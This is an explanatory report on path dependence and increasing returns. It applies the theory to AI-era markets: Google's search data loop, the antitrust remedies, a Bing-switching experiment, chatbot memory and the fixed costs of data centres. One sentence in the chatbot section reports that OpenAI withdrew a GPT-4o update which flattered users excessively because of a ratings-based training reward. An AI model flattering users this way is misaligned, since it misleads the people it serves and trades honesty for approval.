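# Self-Reinforcing Mechanisms That Sustain Arrangements After an AI-Era Juncture

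## How arrangements come to sustain themselves

Social scientists call a process path-dependent when each step along one course makes that course harder to leave. W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea in the economics of technology during the 1980s to explain how a keyboard layout or a railway gauge can persist after the reasons for adopting it are gone. Political scientists and sociologists later applied it to parties, laws and constitutions. Companies, governments and ordinary users are now making decisions about AI, including whose chips to write software for, who will own the data centres and how the police may use facial recognition cameras. Some of these decisions may become harder to undo each year. AI development is far from finished, though, so evidence from 2026 can show how strongly an outcome is held in place today, but not that it is permanent.

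A juncture is a period when several arrangements are possible and the choice among them shapes what follows. An arrangement is whatever persists afterward, whether a market structure, a technical standard, a rule, an institution or a distribution of power.

The cause of a choice at a juncture often differs from what keeps the choice in place. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick, in a survey of the path-dependence debate, traces this gauge to George Stephenson, the British engineer who built the early modern railways. Stephenson had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it, although most engineers have since preferred something broader. His habit explains the original choice, but not why railways still lay track to the same width when none of the original track or rolling stock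 remains in use. The gauge persists because new wheels must fit existing track and vice versa, and because a line with its own gauge cannot exchange trains with its neighbours.

The political scientist Paul Pierson distinguishes two uses of "path dependence" in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In the broad use, it means only that earlier events affect later ones. A union that organises 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to organise 100% than if it used to organise 10%, but that history need not push the union further in either direction. In the narrow use, which Pierson adopts and this report follows from here on, moving along a path makes further movement along it more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to the benefits of switching. Economists call this increasing returns. The narrow use concerns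 what happens after the juncture, and the juncture itself need not be dramatic, since a small event at the right time can have consequences as lasting as those of a war or a revolution.

### The urn and the adoption model

The simplest model of such a loop is the Pólya urn. A very large urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two thirds or one third. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mix settles. The share at which it settles can't be predicted at the start, because after n draws the number of reds drawn is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n.

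Pierson reproduces Arthur's list of four features that such processes share. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start. An early push has more effect than a late one of the same size. Accidents do not average out, because later choices build on them. Finally, the option that wins may be worse in the long run than one that lost. The urn cannot illustrate this last feature, because none of its colours is better than another.

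Nobody chooses anything in an urn, either. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) put people into the model. Users arrive one at a time and adopt either A or B. Some like A better and others like B better, but each also gains from every earlier user who made the same choice. Take a user who prefers B. On its own merits A is worth a to her and B is worth b, with b larger than a, and each fellow adopter adds s. If A has n_A adopters so far and B has n_B, she compares

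a + s·n_A with b + s·n_B

and takes A, against her own taste, once

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

Suppose b − a is 10. If each fellow adopter adds 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 20. Once A is further ahead than that, people who like B better take A anyway, and B gets no new users at all. If each fellow adopter adds only 0.1, A needs a lead of more than 100. (The payoffs that Puffert reproduces from Arthur have a preference gap of 2 and a gain of 0.1, which also comes to 20: with 80 adopters of A and fewer than 60 of B, A pays everyone more.)

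Before either side reaches its threshold, users follow their own taste, so the lead depends on who happens to arrive next. If the two kinds of user are equally common and equally attached to their favourite, the lead behaves like a running tally of coin tosses, and the standard results for such tallies show how much s matters. Reaching a lead of 20 takes about 400 adoptions on average, while reaching 100 takes about 10,000. A head start of 10 users raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 75% when the threshold is 20, but only to about 55% when it is 100. A loop can therefore exist but be too weak to settle much before something else changes the contest.

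The model also assumes that s stays constant however many people have already adopted, which should be checked in each case. If the thousandth adopter adds much less than the tenth, a lead that once looked decisive may never be enough to settle the outcome. The sociologist Jürgen Beyer points out in *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!* ("Not all path dependence is alike", 2005) that Arthur thought diminishing returns were normal in most of the economy. For example, a coffee grower who keeps expanding ends up planting worse land. Arthur expected increasing returns mainly in technologies that depend on knowledge.

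He attributed them to four sources:

- Set-up costs. Where an option needs a large outlay before it yields anything, further use spreads the outlay over more output, and people have good reason to stay with what they have already built.
- Learning effects. Experience makes people better at using a complex system and suggests improvements to it.
- Coordination effects. Each user gains when others choose the same thing, especially where the option needs matching infrastructure. More cars bring more garages and filling stations, which bring more cars.
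- Adaptive expectations. People who fear ending up with the losing option back the one they expect to win, and by doing so help it to win.

Combining the four sources into the single number s simplifies the algebra but doesn't help anyone who wants to weaken the loop, because a remedy for one source may not affect another. For example, a converter between two formats reduces coordination effects but doesn't change a sunk investment. The economic historian Douglass North later argued that all four sources operate in institutions as well as technologies, and that institutions have a fifth source when each works better because the others are in place.

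### Why politics is more prone to such loops

Pierson goes further than North and argues that politics is unusually prone to increasing returns, partly because it depends on collective action. A dissatisfied worker can change jobs without waiting for anyone else, but in politics what a person gets depends mostly on what others do. Coming second may also bring nothing, so people put their effort where they expect others to put theirs. Organising takes a lot of resources at the start, and groups that survive this stage tend to last. Pierson cites a count by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. The count shows that large associations often persist, but it is weaker evidence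 that their persistence is self-reinforcing, because an association might also last simply because people still want what it offers.

Politics also has many binding rules. A law applies even to people who dislike it, and leaving is often impossible or ruinous. People therefore acquire skills, contacts and even identities that suit the existing rules, and lose them if the rules change.

Pierson adds power to Arthur's four sources and describes it as "quite distinct" from anything in Arthur or North. Those who hold political authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which gives them more authority to rewrite them again. A small advantage can become a large one this way, even if nobody outside the winning group benefits from the arrangement. Unlike coordination effects, which reward each person who joins, power can keep an arrangement going against the wishes of most people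 who live under it.

Pierson draws on a long argument among political scientists to explain why power is hard to measure. When two groups are evenly matched, they fight in the open. As the gap widens, the weaker group stops fighting battles it expects to lose, or comes to accept the stronger group's views, and open conflict disappears. Critics replied that nobody could test this claim, since contentment and subjection look alike from outside. Pierson's answer is to follow the relationship over a long period, because groups that seem at peace now may have fought openly in the past.

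His remaining reason is that politics is murky. It has no equivalent of price to show that something is going wrong, and long chains of cause and effect separate a vote from its results. People therefore rely on mental maps of how politics works, and they tend to discard information that does not fit those maps.

Several features of politics make these loops harder to break. Government agencies rarely face a competitor ready to take their customers. Politicians who make a change face the difficulties now, while their successors get the benefits. In 1981, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that would arrive in 2010. Designers also often make institutions hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold office one day. The US Constitution, for example, requires several supermajorities for an amendment.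 Such rules also bind the people who write them, who may accept this in order to bind everyone else.

Governments have one advantage over markets, which Pierson mentions in a footnote. They can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with the metric system. He considers this a modest exception because switching costs were low and the main difficulty was getting people to switch together.

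Some scholars dispute the general claim. Beyer cites Gerard Alexander, who studied democratic institutions and found that politicians often gain from revising them, that revision is usually fairly easy, and that the people involved keep pressing for it. Beyer also cites Helmut Leipold, who would restrict increasing returns to conventions that enforce themselves, such as language or driving on one side of the road. Leipold argues that the logic no longer applies once people can profit by breaking a rule and somebody has to police it. This is a serious restriction because most laws need policing. But it largely doesn't affect the argument about power, which suggests treating power as a separate mechanism.

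### Four grounds of reproduction, and backlash

According to Beyer, the sociologist James Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) distinguishes four reasons why people keep reproducing an institution.

An arrangement persists for utilitarian reasons when people go along with it because they rationally calculate that they are better off doing so. Arthur's four sources of self-reinforcement are all utilitarian. An arrangement persists for functional reasons when it survives because it serves some purpose in a larger system, even if an alternative would have served that purpose as well or better.

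When power sustains an institution, an elite keeps it going over the objections of others, and the institution may itself have created that elite. Mahoney takes his example from William Roy's history of the American corporation. Around 1830, a series of chance events put state-owned enterprises on the defensive. Private companies benefited, and their owners used their new influence to promote private enterprise further.

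Legitimation means that people uphold an institution because they think it is right or feel bound by it. For example, American courts adopted English labour law, which was based on the relation of master and servant, when the country's elite already held more liberal views. The courts applied it strictly anyway, because it was the law, until collective bargaining spread in the 1930s and made it look absurdly out of date.

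Mahoney also requires a path to begin with a contingent event, one that prior conditions cannot explain (quoted in the 2012 essay *Path dependency and contingency*). Pierson's narrow definition has no such requirement, which is an advantage when studying AI. A company may have won its position by being better, or a government may have known exactly what it was doing, and the result can still become hard to leave.

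Some sequences do not reinforce their beginnings. In what Mahoney calls a reactive sequence, an early event sets off a chain of responses that may transform or reverse it. His illustration is Jack Goldstone's account of the steam engine. England had few forests and a cold climate, so people burned coal. They exhausted the coal near the surface and dug deeper, the deeper mines flooded, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump them out. Beyer doubts that each step left no alternative and thinks strict chains of this sort are rare. A looser version, in which an arrangement provokes opposition that may undo it, does not require each step to be inevitable. Because of such opposition, evidence that an arrangement strengthens its supporters is never enough on its own to show that the arrangement will last, since it may be strengthening its opponents faster.

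### Would anyone leave a better option unused?

Arthur believed that a market could settle on the worse of two options, and he varied his model to show how. In this version, everyone has the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more for each previous one. Option B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3 each time. With 90 previous adopters, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first person to arrive compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and the gap keeps widening, so nobody ever tries B.

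Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that somebody would see the opportunity. As Puffert presents their argument, whoever owns B can sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. Arthur's own figures illustrate this if the payoffs are read as money. A discount of 6 for the first user, falling by 0.3 with each sale, brings B level with A after 20 users and costs a total of 63. Once B has 90 users, its owner can charge the next one up to 21 before A becomes the better choice.

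Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether anyone could have avoided each supposed market failure. They saw no meaningful inefficiency if nobody could have known better at the time, or if switching would cost more than it gained. Avoidable inefficiency would be a real market failure, but they thought it very unlikely to last and held that nobody had demonstrated a case.

The QWERTY keyboard became the test case. David argued that QWERTY lasted because typing schools and manuals first taught touch-typing on it. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. He cited experiments in which the later Dvorak layout was far better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious and pointed to ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Their argument about the size of the loss was clearly stronger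 than David's, but, as Puffert notes, they never addressed the typing schools. They suggested that makers of rival keyboards could have offered their own training, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. The loop David described may well have existed, even though it did little harm.

Defenders of path dependence have mostly answered that their argument was never about avoidable waste. Kenneth Arrow noted in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the model applies where people have limited information about the future, as they usually do with a new technology. Puffert adds that the outcome of a contest may matter because of who wins, even if society as a whole would do equally well either way. This is important for AI because much of the concern is about who ends up with the money and the authority.

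Pierson concedes that avoidability is a sensible standard for policymakers, who can do little about mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, but it is a poor one for explaining why societies turned out as they did. He also argues that the market's remedy works only when an investor can own the better option and collect the gains. When firms cluster in one region, much of the benefit goes to their neighbours, so no single investor has reason to pay for moving the cluster somewhere better. Nobody can patent a better constitution, either. The remedy also depends on property rights and capital markets, which are themselves institutions that developed over time.

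So the objection is serious for claims about products, particularly where a well-funded rival can spend enough to pass the threshold, but much weaker for claims about rules and power.

### Are increasing returns the real cause?

Beyer reports a different doubt, which Arrow raised in 2003. American farmers adopted mechanical reapers much earlier than English farmers, even though England began with a technical lead. David had traced the difference to the soil. American farmers ploughed new land in a way that suited the machines, but after centuries of cultivation, English fields needed deep furrows, in which reapers worked badly. The obstacle did not depend on the size of a farm or how long anyone used a reaper. Arrow then built a model in which history matters under perfect competition and constant returns. He concluded that the critical factor was investment that people cannot take back,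 and that increasing returns just happened to accompany it in most of the famous cases.

The example shows that history can matter without increasing returns. But nothing in the English fields made deep furrows more attractive each year, and when engineers improved the machines, English farmers adopted them and the difference between the countries disappeared. Beyer concludes more generally that a sequence of events contains no mechanism for its own renewal. An irreversible investment can hold a choice in place while it lasts, and after that only if people have a reason to replace it with more of the same. It therefore matters how soon expensive equipment wears out.

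In *Path Dependence* (2006), Scott Page makes the most thorough case against the link between increasing returns and path dependence. He uses urn models to argue that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to determine where a process ends up.

He shows that increasing returns are not necessary with an urn that holds one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one; green and brown work the same way. Each draw makes its own colour slightly less likely next time, which is the opposite of increasing returns. But painting the reds maroon and the greens brown turns it into an ordinary Pólya urn, which can settle at any mixture of the two colours.

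To show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, Page starts with an urn holding one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour. Drawing brown in period t adds 2^t brown balls. Both colours have increasing returns, since drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, but brown's are so much stronger that it takes over the urn in every run. Page suspects that cars followed this pattern. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had falling costs and growing networks, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But most Americans lived in the countryside, and drivers could carry petrol in a can. He writes that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would probably win nearly every time.

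Page suggests that outcomes depend on history because one choice harms its alternatives. In his QWERTY example, buyers gain when others buy the same keyboard and lose nothing when others buy a different one. If people can own two keyboards, sales of one layout then do not hold back sales of the other, and everyone may eventually own both. The outcome depends on history only when buying one layout makes the other less useful, or when buyers lack the money, space or attention for both.

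Some of this disagreement is over words. Pierson defines increasing returns relative to the alternatives, so a choice that damages its rivals already qualifies, and Page accepts that QWERTY had increasing relative returns. The four-colour urn is also a much less forceful example if red and maroon are treated as a package that reinforces itself, as interdependent institutions may do. But the argument about sufficiency still holds, and it matters in practice because a growing lead can come from a self-reinforcing loop or from plain superiority. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a different early leader would have kept its lead, and whether customers who can cheaply use two suppliers continue to do so.

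Page sets a demanding test for claims that history has permanent effects. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed odds of moving between them, and some route from any state to any other, then the share of time it spends in each state in the long run does not depend on where it began. Anyone claiming permanence has to show which of these conditions fails. Usually that means showing that return is impossible, not just difficult. But the long run can be very long, and an arrangement that would dissolve in two centuries may still matter a great deal to the people living under it.

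### What ends each mechanism

Beyer accepts that arrangements sustain themselves but objects to treating them all as equally hard to change. If different mechanisms sustain them, what it takes to change them should also vary.

| What sustains the arrangement | How it does so | What can end it, according to Beyer |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Use makes further use more attractive | Expectations turn against it; competition comes from a new direction; switching becomes cheap or easy to price; returns start to fall |
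| Sequence | Earlier events cannot be undone | Later events cancel or override their effects |
| Function | It serves a need of a larger system | The need changes; side effects grow; a substitute appears |
| Complementarity | Connected parts work better together | One part changes anyway and the rest follow; the joint benefit stops mattering |
| Power | Those it favours protect it | Opponents gain strength; revolution, or gradual change from within |
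| Legitimacy | People believe it is right | Rival interpretations spread; it plainly contradicts its purpose |
| Conformity | Copying others saves deciding under uncertainty | A crisis or an innovation discredits the model that everyone copies |

His examples from technology show that lock-in can end, since several textbook cases had ended by the time he wrote. The VHS cassette beat Betamax but then gave way to the DVD, a different kind of product against which VHS's advantage over other tapes counted for little. A change in expectations can also end lock-in. In its early days the compact disc had disputed sound quality, cost more than vinyl and made existing record collections worthless. But the record industry was clearly committed to the disc, so buyers concluded that vinyl was finished. That belief contributed to vinyl's decline, and the feedback loop that had protected vinyl now favored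 the disc.

An arrangement's success can also undermine it. A well in a dry region survives because people need the water, but drawing that water may lower the water table until the well runs dry. Beyer uses this example to show that a functional arrangement can fail from within, whereas Mahoney rated such arrangements the most stable and expected only an outside shock to end them.

People who understand a mechanism can use it deliberately. When Microsoft entered the games-console market, it built a more powerful console than its competitors', waited until enough games were ready and sold the console for less than it cost to make. Microsoft was applying Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy, which took a company with that much money. Beyer acknowledges that such interventions are difficult and that reforms don't always turn out as planned. His analysis gives some idea of how a path might end but,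 as he admits, not when.

Pierson would agree with much of this. He too expects change to continue within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanism that held the arrangement in place. He differs mainly in emphasis, but the difference affects what counts as evidence. To judge whether an arrangement will last, one needs to know what produces its stability and whether that is still working, not just how long it has been stable.

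For any arrangement that AI has helped to create or might help to preserve, this comes down to four questions.

1. What is the loop? An answer has to name who does what, and how the result makes them or others more likely to do it again. "The company is large and getting larger" does not qualify.
2. How strong is it? In Arthur's terms this means the size of s compared with b − a, and whether s shrinks as adoption grows. For power or legitimacy no such number exists, and one has to ask whether the people an arrangement favours really do gain the means to protect it, and whether they use them successfully.
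3. What would break it? Falling switching costs do little against a government that forbids switching, and a change of government does little for a customer whose software runs on only one kind of chip.
4. What does AI change? It could raise the gain from each additional user, or lower the cost of moving to a competitor, and it might do both in the same market. Outside markets, it could let a government enforce a rule with fewer people whose cooperation it needs, or help the rule's opponents to organise.

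## Google Search: how far usage data protects a leader

Google receives nearly 90% of search queries in the United States. One explanation for its lead is a data feedback loop, or data flywheel, a learning effect that runs on records of what users do. Suppose someone types a query, skips the first two results and clicks the third. Google stores the query and the click. When enough people make the same choice, its software moves that result to the top, and the next person finds the answer sooner. If better results attract more users, Google gets more clicks to learn from.

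For the loop to work, more data has to improve the results, and better results have to bring in users. Google has long argued that the improvement from more data fades quickly as data accumulates. If a search engine's error rate falls in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data, doubling the data cuts errors by about 7%, and halving them takes 1,024 times as much data. An engine with nine times its rival's data would make about 20% fewer errors. If the error rate fell as n^(−0.5) instead, it would make two thirds fewer. In Arthur's model, a small exponent means that s, the gain each user brings to the others, shrinks fast as users accumulate.

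An engine's total amount of data can also be misleading, because much of what it learns is specific to individual queries. Another million clicks on a popular query may not improve its results at all, while a few clicks on a new query may improve them a lot.

### What the court found about scale

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in United States v. Google that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The company had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars for exclusive default placement, and half of all queries reached it through those contracts. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies describes how much data Google has as a result. Users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Navboost, one of Google's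 main ranking systems, uses 13 months of queries and clicks. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

The gap is widest for rare queries. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases from a single week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. That comparison counts each phrase once, however often people searched for it, so it overstates the difference most users experience. Still, rare queries make up about a third of all searches, according to a Google document. A witness for Bing testified that the search engine struggles with rare, local and very recent queries partly because it receives so few of them. Poor answers then drive users away, which leaves a small search engine with even less data.

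The court also described a financial feedback loop in which more queries let Google sell more advertising, and the revenue pays for the next round of default contracts. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Witnesses testified that its distribution partners could not afford to switch to a rival.

These findings establish that the data loop exists, but not how strong it is. Google asked the court to work out how much of its scale came from the illegal contracts, but the court held that the law required no such figure. It accepted that returns to data diminish at some point but thought that point was "far from established". One piece of evidence in the case suggests that AI is already reducing the need for click data. Google trained RankEmbed, a ranking model that matches queries to pages by meaning, on a hundredth of the data earlier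 models used. It still gave better results, and helped most with rare queries.

### Paying people to use Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanations for Google's market share in an experiment with real users. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 people who completed the two-month study, 96% had started out using Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to several groups.

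| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 2.5% in the last week |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 60% during the two weeks, 22% in the last week |
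| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% during the two days, about 40% after four weeks |

Hardly anyone in the Active Choice group left Google, which suggests that its share does not depend much on the trouble of changing a default. Among the few participants who started with Bing, 14% moved to Google when given the same choice. A choice screen on every device could therefore increase Google's share.

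By contrast, a third of the people who had switched to Bing for the money chose to stay when the payments stopped after two weeks. They had faced the same choice as the Active Choice group and differed only in having tried Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of them said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users had no strong preference to begin with, and an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% for two weeks. An offer of $25 raised it only to 74%, because some people strongly prefer Google.

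Inattention explains much of the result in the Default Change group. Its members had agreed to use Bing for only two days, yet they stayed with it more often than people the researchers prompted to choose again. When asked why, 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of search engine choice to these results. They estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default, and that the cost of switching is less than a cent. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%. Correcting the beliefs alone would raise it by about nine points. Google would still have three quarters of the market, mostly because people like it better. But part of its lead comes from a loop that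 doesn't depend on click data. People who never use Bing don't find out that they underrate it, so they see no reason to try it, and with a paid default, nothing else prompts them to.

### How much more data is worth

Allcott and colleagues studied the data loop separately with Bing's internal logs. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year and tracked, over the next year, how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, people who search for a news story early may be keener to read about it than later searchers. To account for this, they used only the changes in clicks that they could predict from which page Bing ranked first.

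They found that each doubling of searches for a query raises the share in which users click the top result by a roughly constant amount, about half a percentage point on their estimates. If Bing had all of Google's data, users would click its top result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. Two earlier studies they cite found gains of a similar size. He et al. (2017) found an improvement of about 2 points as a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, where the Bing estimates imply 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found an improvement of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, where the Bing estimates imply 6.1.

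It is even more doubtful that better results bring in users. The browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for half of the people in the $10 group. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, more than ten times the change that Google's data would bring. Participants rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 points. That fall could be chance, though the experiment can't exclude one of up to 9 points.

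In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, removing all the frictions raised Bing's share by 13 points. Letting quality respond to usage added only another tenth of a point. Giving Bing Google's data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. On these numbers, feedback from usage data to quality can't explain Google's lead over Bing on desktop computers.

This doesn't settle the matter for every rival. The researchers call this part of their work speculative, and it covers only clicks and queries, not other advantages of size such as spreading the cost of indexing the web. The court, which had an earlier version of the study, pointed out that Bing's quality on desktop is already comparable to Google's. More data might help Bing more on phones, where it receives 1.3% of queries. It might also help a newcomer more, because if each doubling of data is worth about the same, a company with very little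 data would go through many doublings at once by receiving Google's. Microsoft and Google both have some connection to the study, since Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google.

### Sharing the data, and the appeal

The US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share data with qualifying competitors. It reasoned that an antitrust remedy should deny a monopolist the fruits of its violation, and it counted Google's extra queries among them. It also expected the data to help rivals handle rare queries. Qualifying competitors receive certain data from Google's search index once. At least twice, they also receive the records of queries and user behaviour used to build RankEmbed and Glue, a large query log that includes Navboost's data. Google keeps its ranking models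 and its advertising data. Google had objected that rivals would free-ride on its work and that everyone would have less reason to innovate, and the court capped the number of releases partly for that reason. Google must also supply search results and search ads to competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

Google may still pay for defaults, but it may no longer sign exclusive contracts or make its payments depend on keeping a default for more than a year. The court feared that banning payments would hurt the companies that receive them, in some cases severely. It also hoped that well-funded AI companies could now bid against Google. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the ruling largely allows the conduct at the centre of the case to continue.

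The experiment partly supports this criticism, because shared data does little for a search engine that nobody tries. But it also suggests that banning the payments could hurt users. If Bing became the default everywhere, Google's share would fall by 39 points in the simulation, but users would be worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would shift 15 points of market share and leave users almost no worse off. Neither the ruling nor the payment ban its critics want would do this.

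No one yet knows whether the remedy works. It took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google had not had to hand over any data by late May, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The committee in charge of the details had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for who counts as a competitor. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that at the end of October the judge was still worried about the delays.

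Google is trying to overturn the whole ruling. In its May brief, it argued that it had won on merit and that no evidence showed its partners would have chosen a rival without the contracts. If that argument fails, it wants the court at least to exclude AI companies from the shared data. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the states defended the ruling in July and asked the appeals court to consider a payment ban. The states argue that without a ban the money loop would continue, because Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court has scheduled oral argument for January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reported in late November in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January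 Arguments*.

### Do chatbots have the same loop?

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Search engines mostly learn across users. One person's click improves the results for everyone, including people who have never used Google, so the data helps a leader win new customers as well as keep existing ones. Learning about one user, as when a music service learns a listener's taste, acts like a switching cost for that listener but offers nothing to a newcomer. Letting people take their own records with them might make switching easier, but making companies pool their data would do little to help.

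There is little evidence so far that chatbots gain much from learning across users. Developers train a base model mainly on text from the web, then train it further on narrower collections of examples. Google, which has the world's largest collection of search clicks, considered using them to train its base Gemini models but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost, according to testimony cited by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Microsoft and OpenAI apparently don't use search clicks for their base models either. Google does use some search data in the later training of a model that writes the AI summaries in its search results. But the court found no sign that, by 2025, Google's scale in search had made its AI products better than its rivals', and it did not order Google to share this training data.

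Search data matters more to chatbots when they look things up. To answer a question about something recent or obscure, a chatbot often retrieves web pages first, a step called grounding, which requires a good search engine. A witness from OpenAI estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT relies on rare queries. Access to Google's results is therefore valuable to AI companies even if its click data isn't. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the technical committee told the judge in November 2026 that Google could feasibly supply its results to AI companies while blocking their use for grounding. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the European Commission ordered Google in July to share query, click, view and ranking data with rivals, including AI services that search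 the web. Google has challenged that order in court.

Conversations are harder to learn from than clicks. A user who clicks on a search result chooses it over others, but a chat usually offers no alternatives to compare, and a user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. Companies still want the data, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. Developers can use these records to see what people ask for and decide what to improve, but the records can be misleading as a measure of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company later attributed part of the problem to a new training reward that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

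Coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, leave more informative records. Their logs include each attempt, the resulting error and whether the programmer kept the result. But an AI developer can find out whether code works without customers, by giving a model problems, testing its answers and training it on the results, as often as its computers allow. It can also train on examples that another model writes or grades, or on a rival's outputs. These substitutes for usage data are weaker where no test captures what people want, such as whether a colleague will be able to maintain the code next year. If usage data protects a leader in AI, it is most likely to do so in that kind of work.

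In the theoretical model of a strong loop in Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a better AI system attracts more use, use yields private feedback data, and the data improves the system, while old data loses its value. When learning outpaces this decay by enough, a market of evenly matched firms becomes unstable and one of them takes over. A much simpler model shows why. Let D be the leader's advantage in data. If the advantage brings in extra data at a rate of gD a year and loses value at a rate of δD a year, it changes at a rate of (g − δ)D a year. With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the advantage shrinks by about a third within a year, while with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it grows by about half.

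Zhang and Zhang's result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that a few suppliers compete with perfect information about one another, that customers care how capable a system is compared with its rivals, and that computing power and data together bring increasing economic returns. They acknowledge that technical performance shows diminishing returns, but argue that its value to customers rises faster than performance does. Search users in the Bing experiment hardly reacted to much worse results, which is the opposite of what this argument requires. Businesses buying AI may well be more demanding, but that would have to be measured. The paper's simulations can't measure it, because they add no mechanism beyond those in the theory.

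Stored memory is the clearest case of a chatbot learning about one user. Several chatbots now keep notes on past conversations, so a user doesn't have to explain her job or preferences each time. Before she switches, a rival has to be better by more than the notes are worth to her, and that value may grow the longer she stays. For now, much of this memory is ordinary text that people can copy. Anthropic, for example, lets people bring to Claude a summary that another chatbot has written about them. Most people should therefore lose little stored memory by switching.

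A chatbot's memory may protect a leader mainly by making rivals seem worse at first. Many Google users came to like Bing within two weeks, and Bing did not need much information about them. Someone who tries a new chatbot for an afternoon compares it with one that has months of notes on her work. She may decide that the new one is worse when it only lacks those notes, and go back before learning that she could have transferred them in a few minutes.

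## The data-centre build-out: fixed costs and expectations

An AI developer has to spend a great deal before it earns anything. It trains a model on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres it owns or rents, and training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. This is a set-up cost, the first source on Arthur's list.

Economists write the average cost of a unit as

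F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of supplying one more. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $1 per million tokens. A firm that sells 10^9 million tokens pays $1 per million for training and $1 for running, or $2 in all. A firm that sells 10^8 million pays $10 for training and $1 for running, or $11. If both charge $5, the first earns $3 on every million tokens and the second loses $6. The first can then cut its price, win more customers and lower its average cost again.

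This advantage shrinks with size. Doubling its sales saves the small firm $5 per million tokens but saves the large one only 50 cents. Google is much larger than either, and its models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli report on the company's third-quarter results for 2026. At that rate, Google matches the large firm's sales in about three weeks, and a $1 billion training run spread over a year would cost it 6 cents per million tokens. A rival with a tenth of Google's volume would pay 60 cents. The comparison is rough because Google's count presumably includes tokens that nobody pays for. A training bill of this size can shut out small developers, but it gives large ones little advantage over each other.

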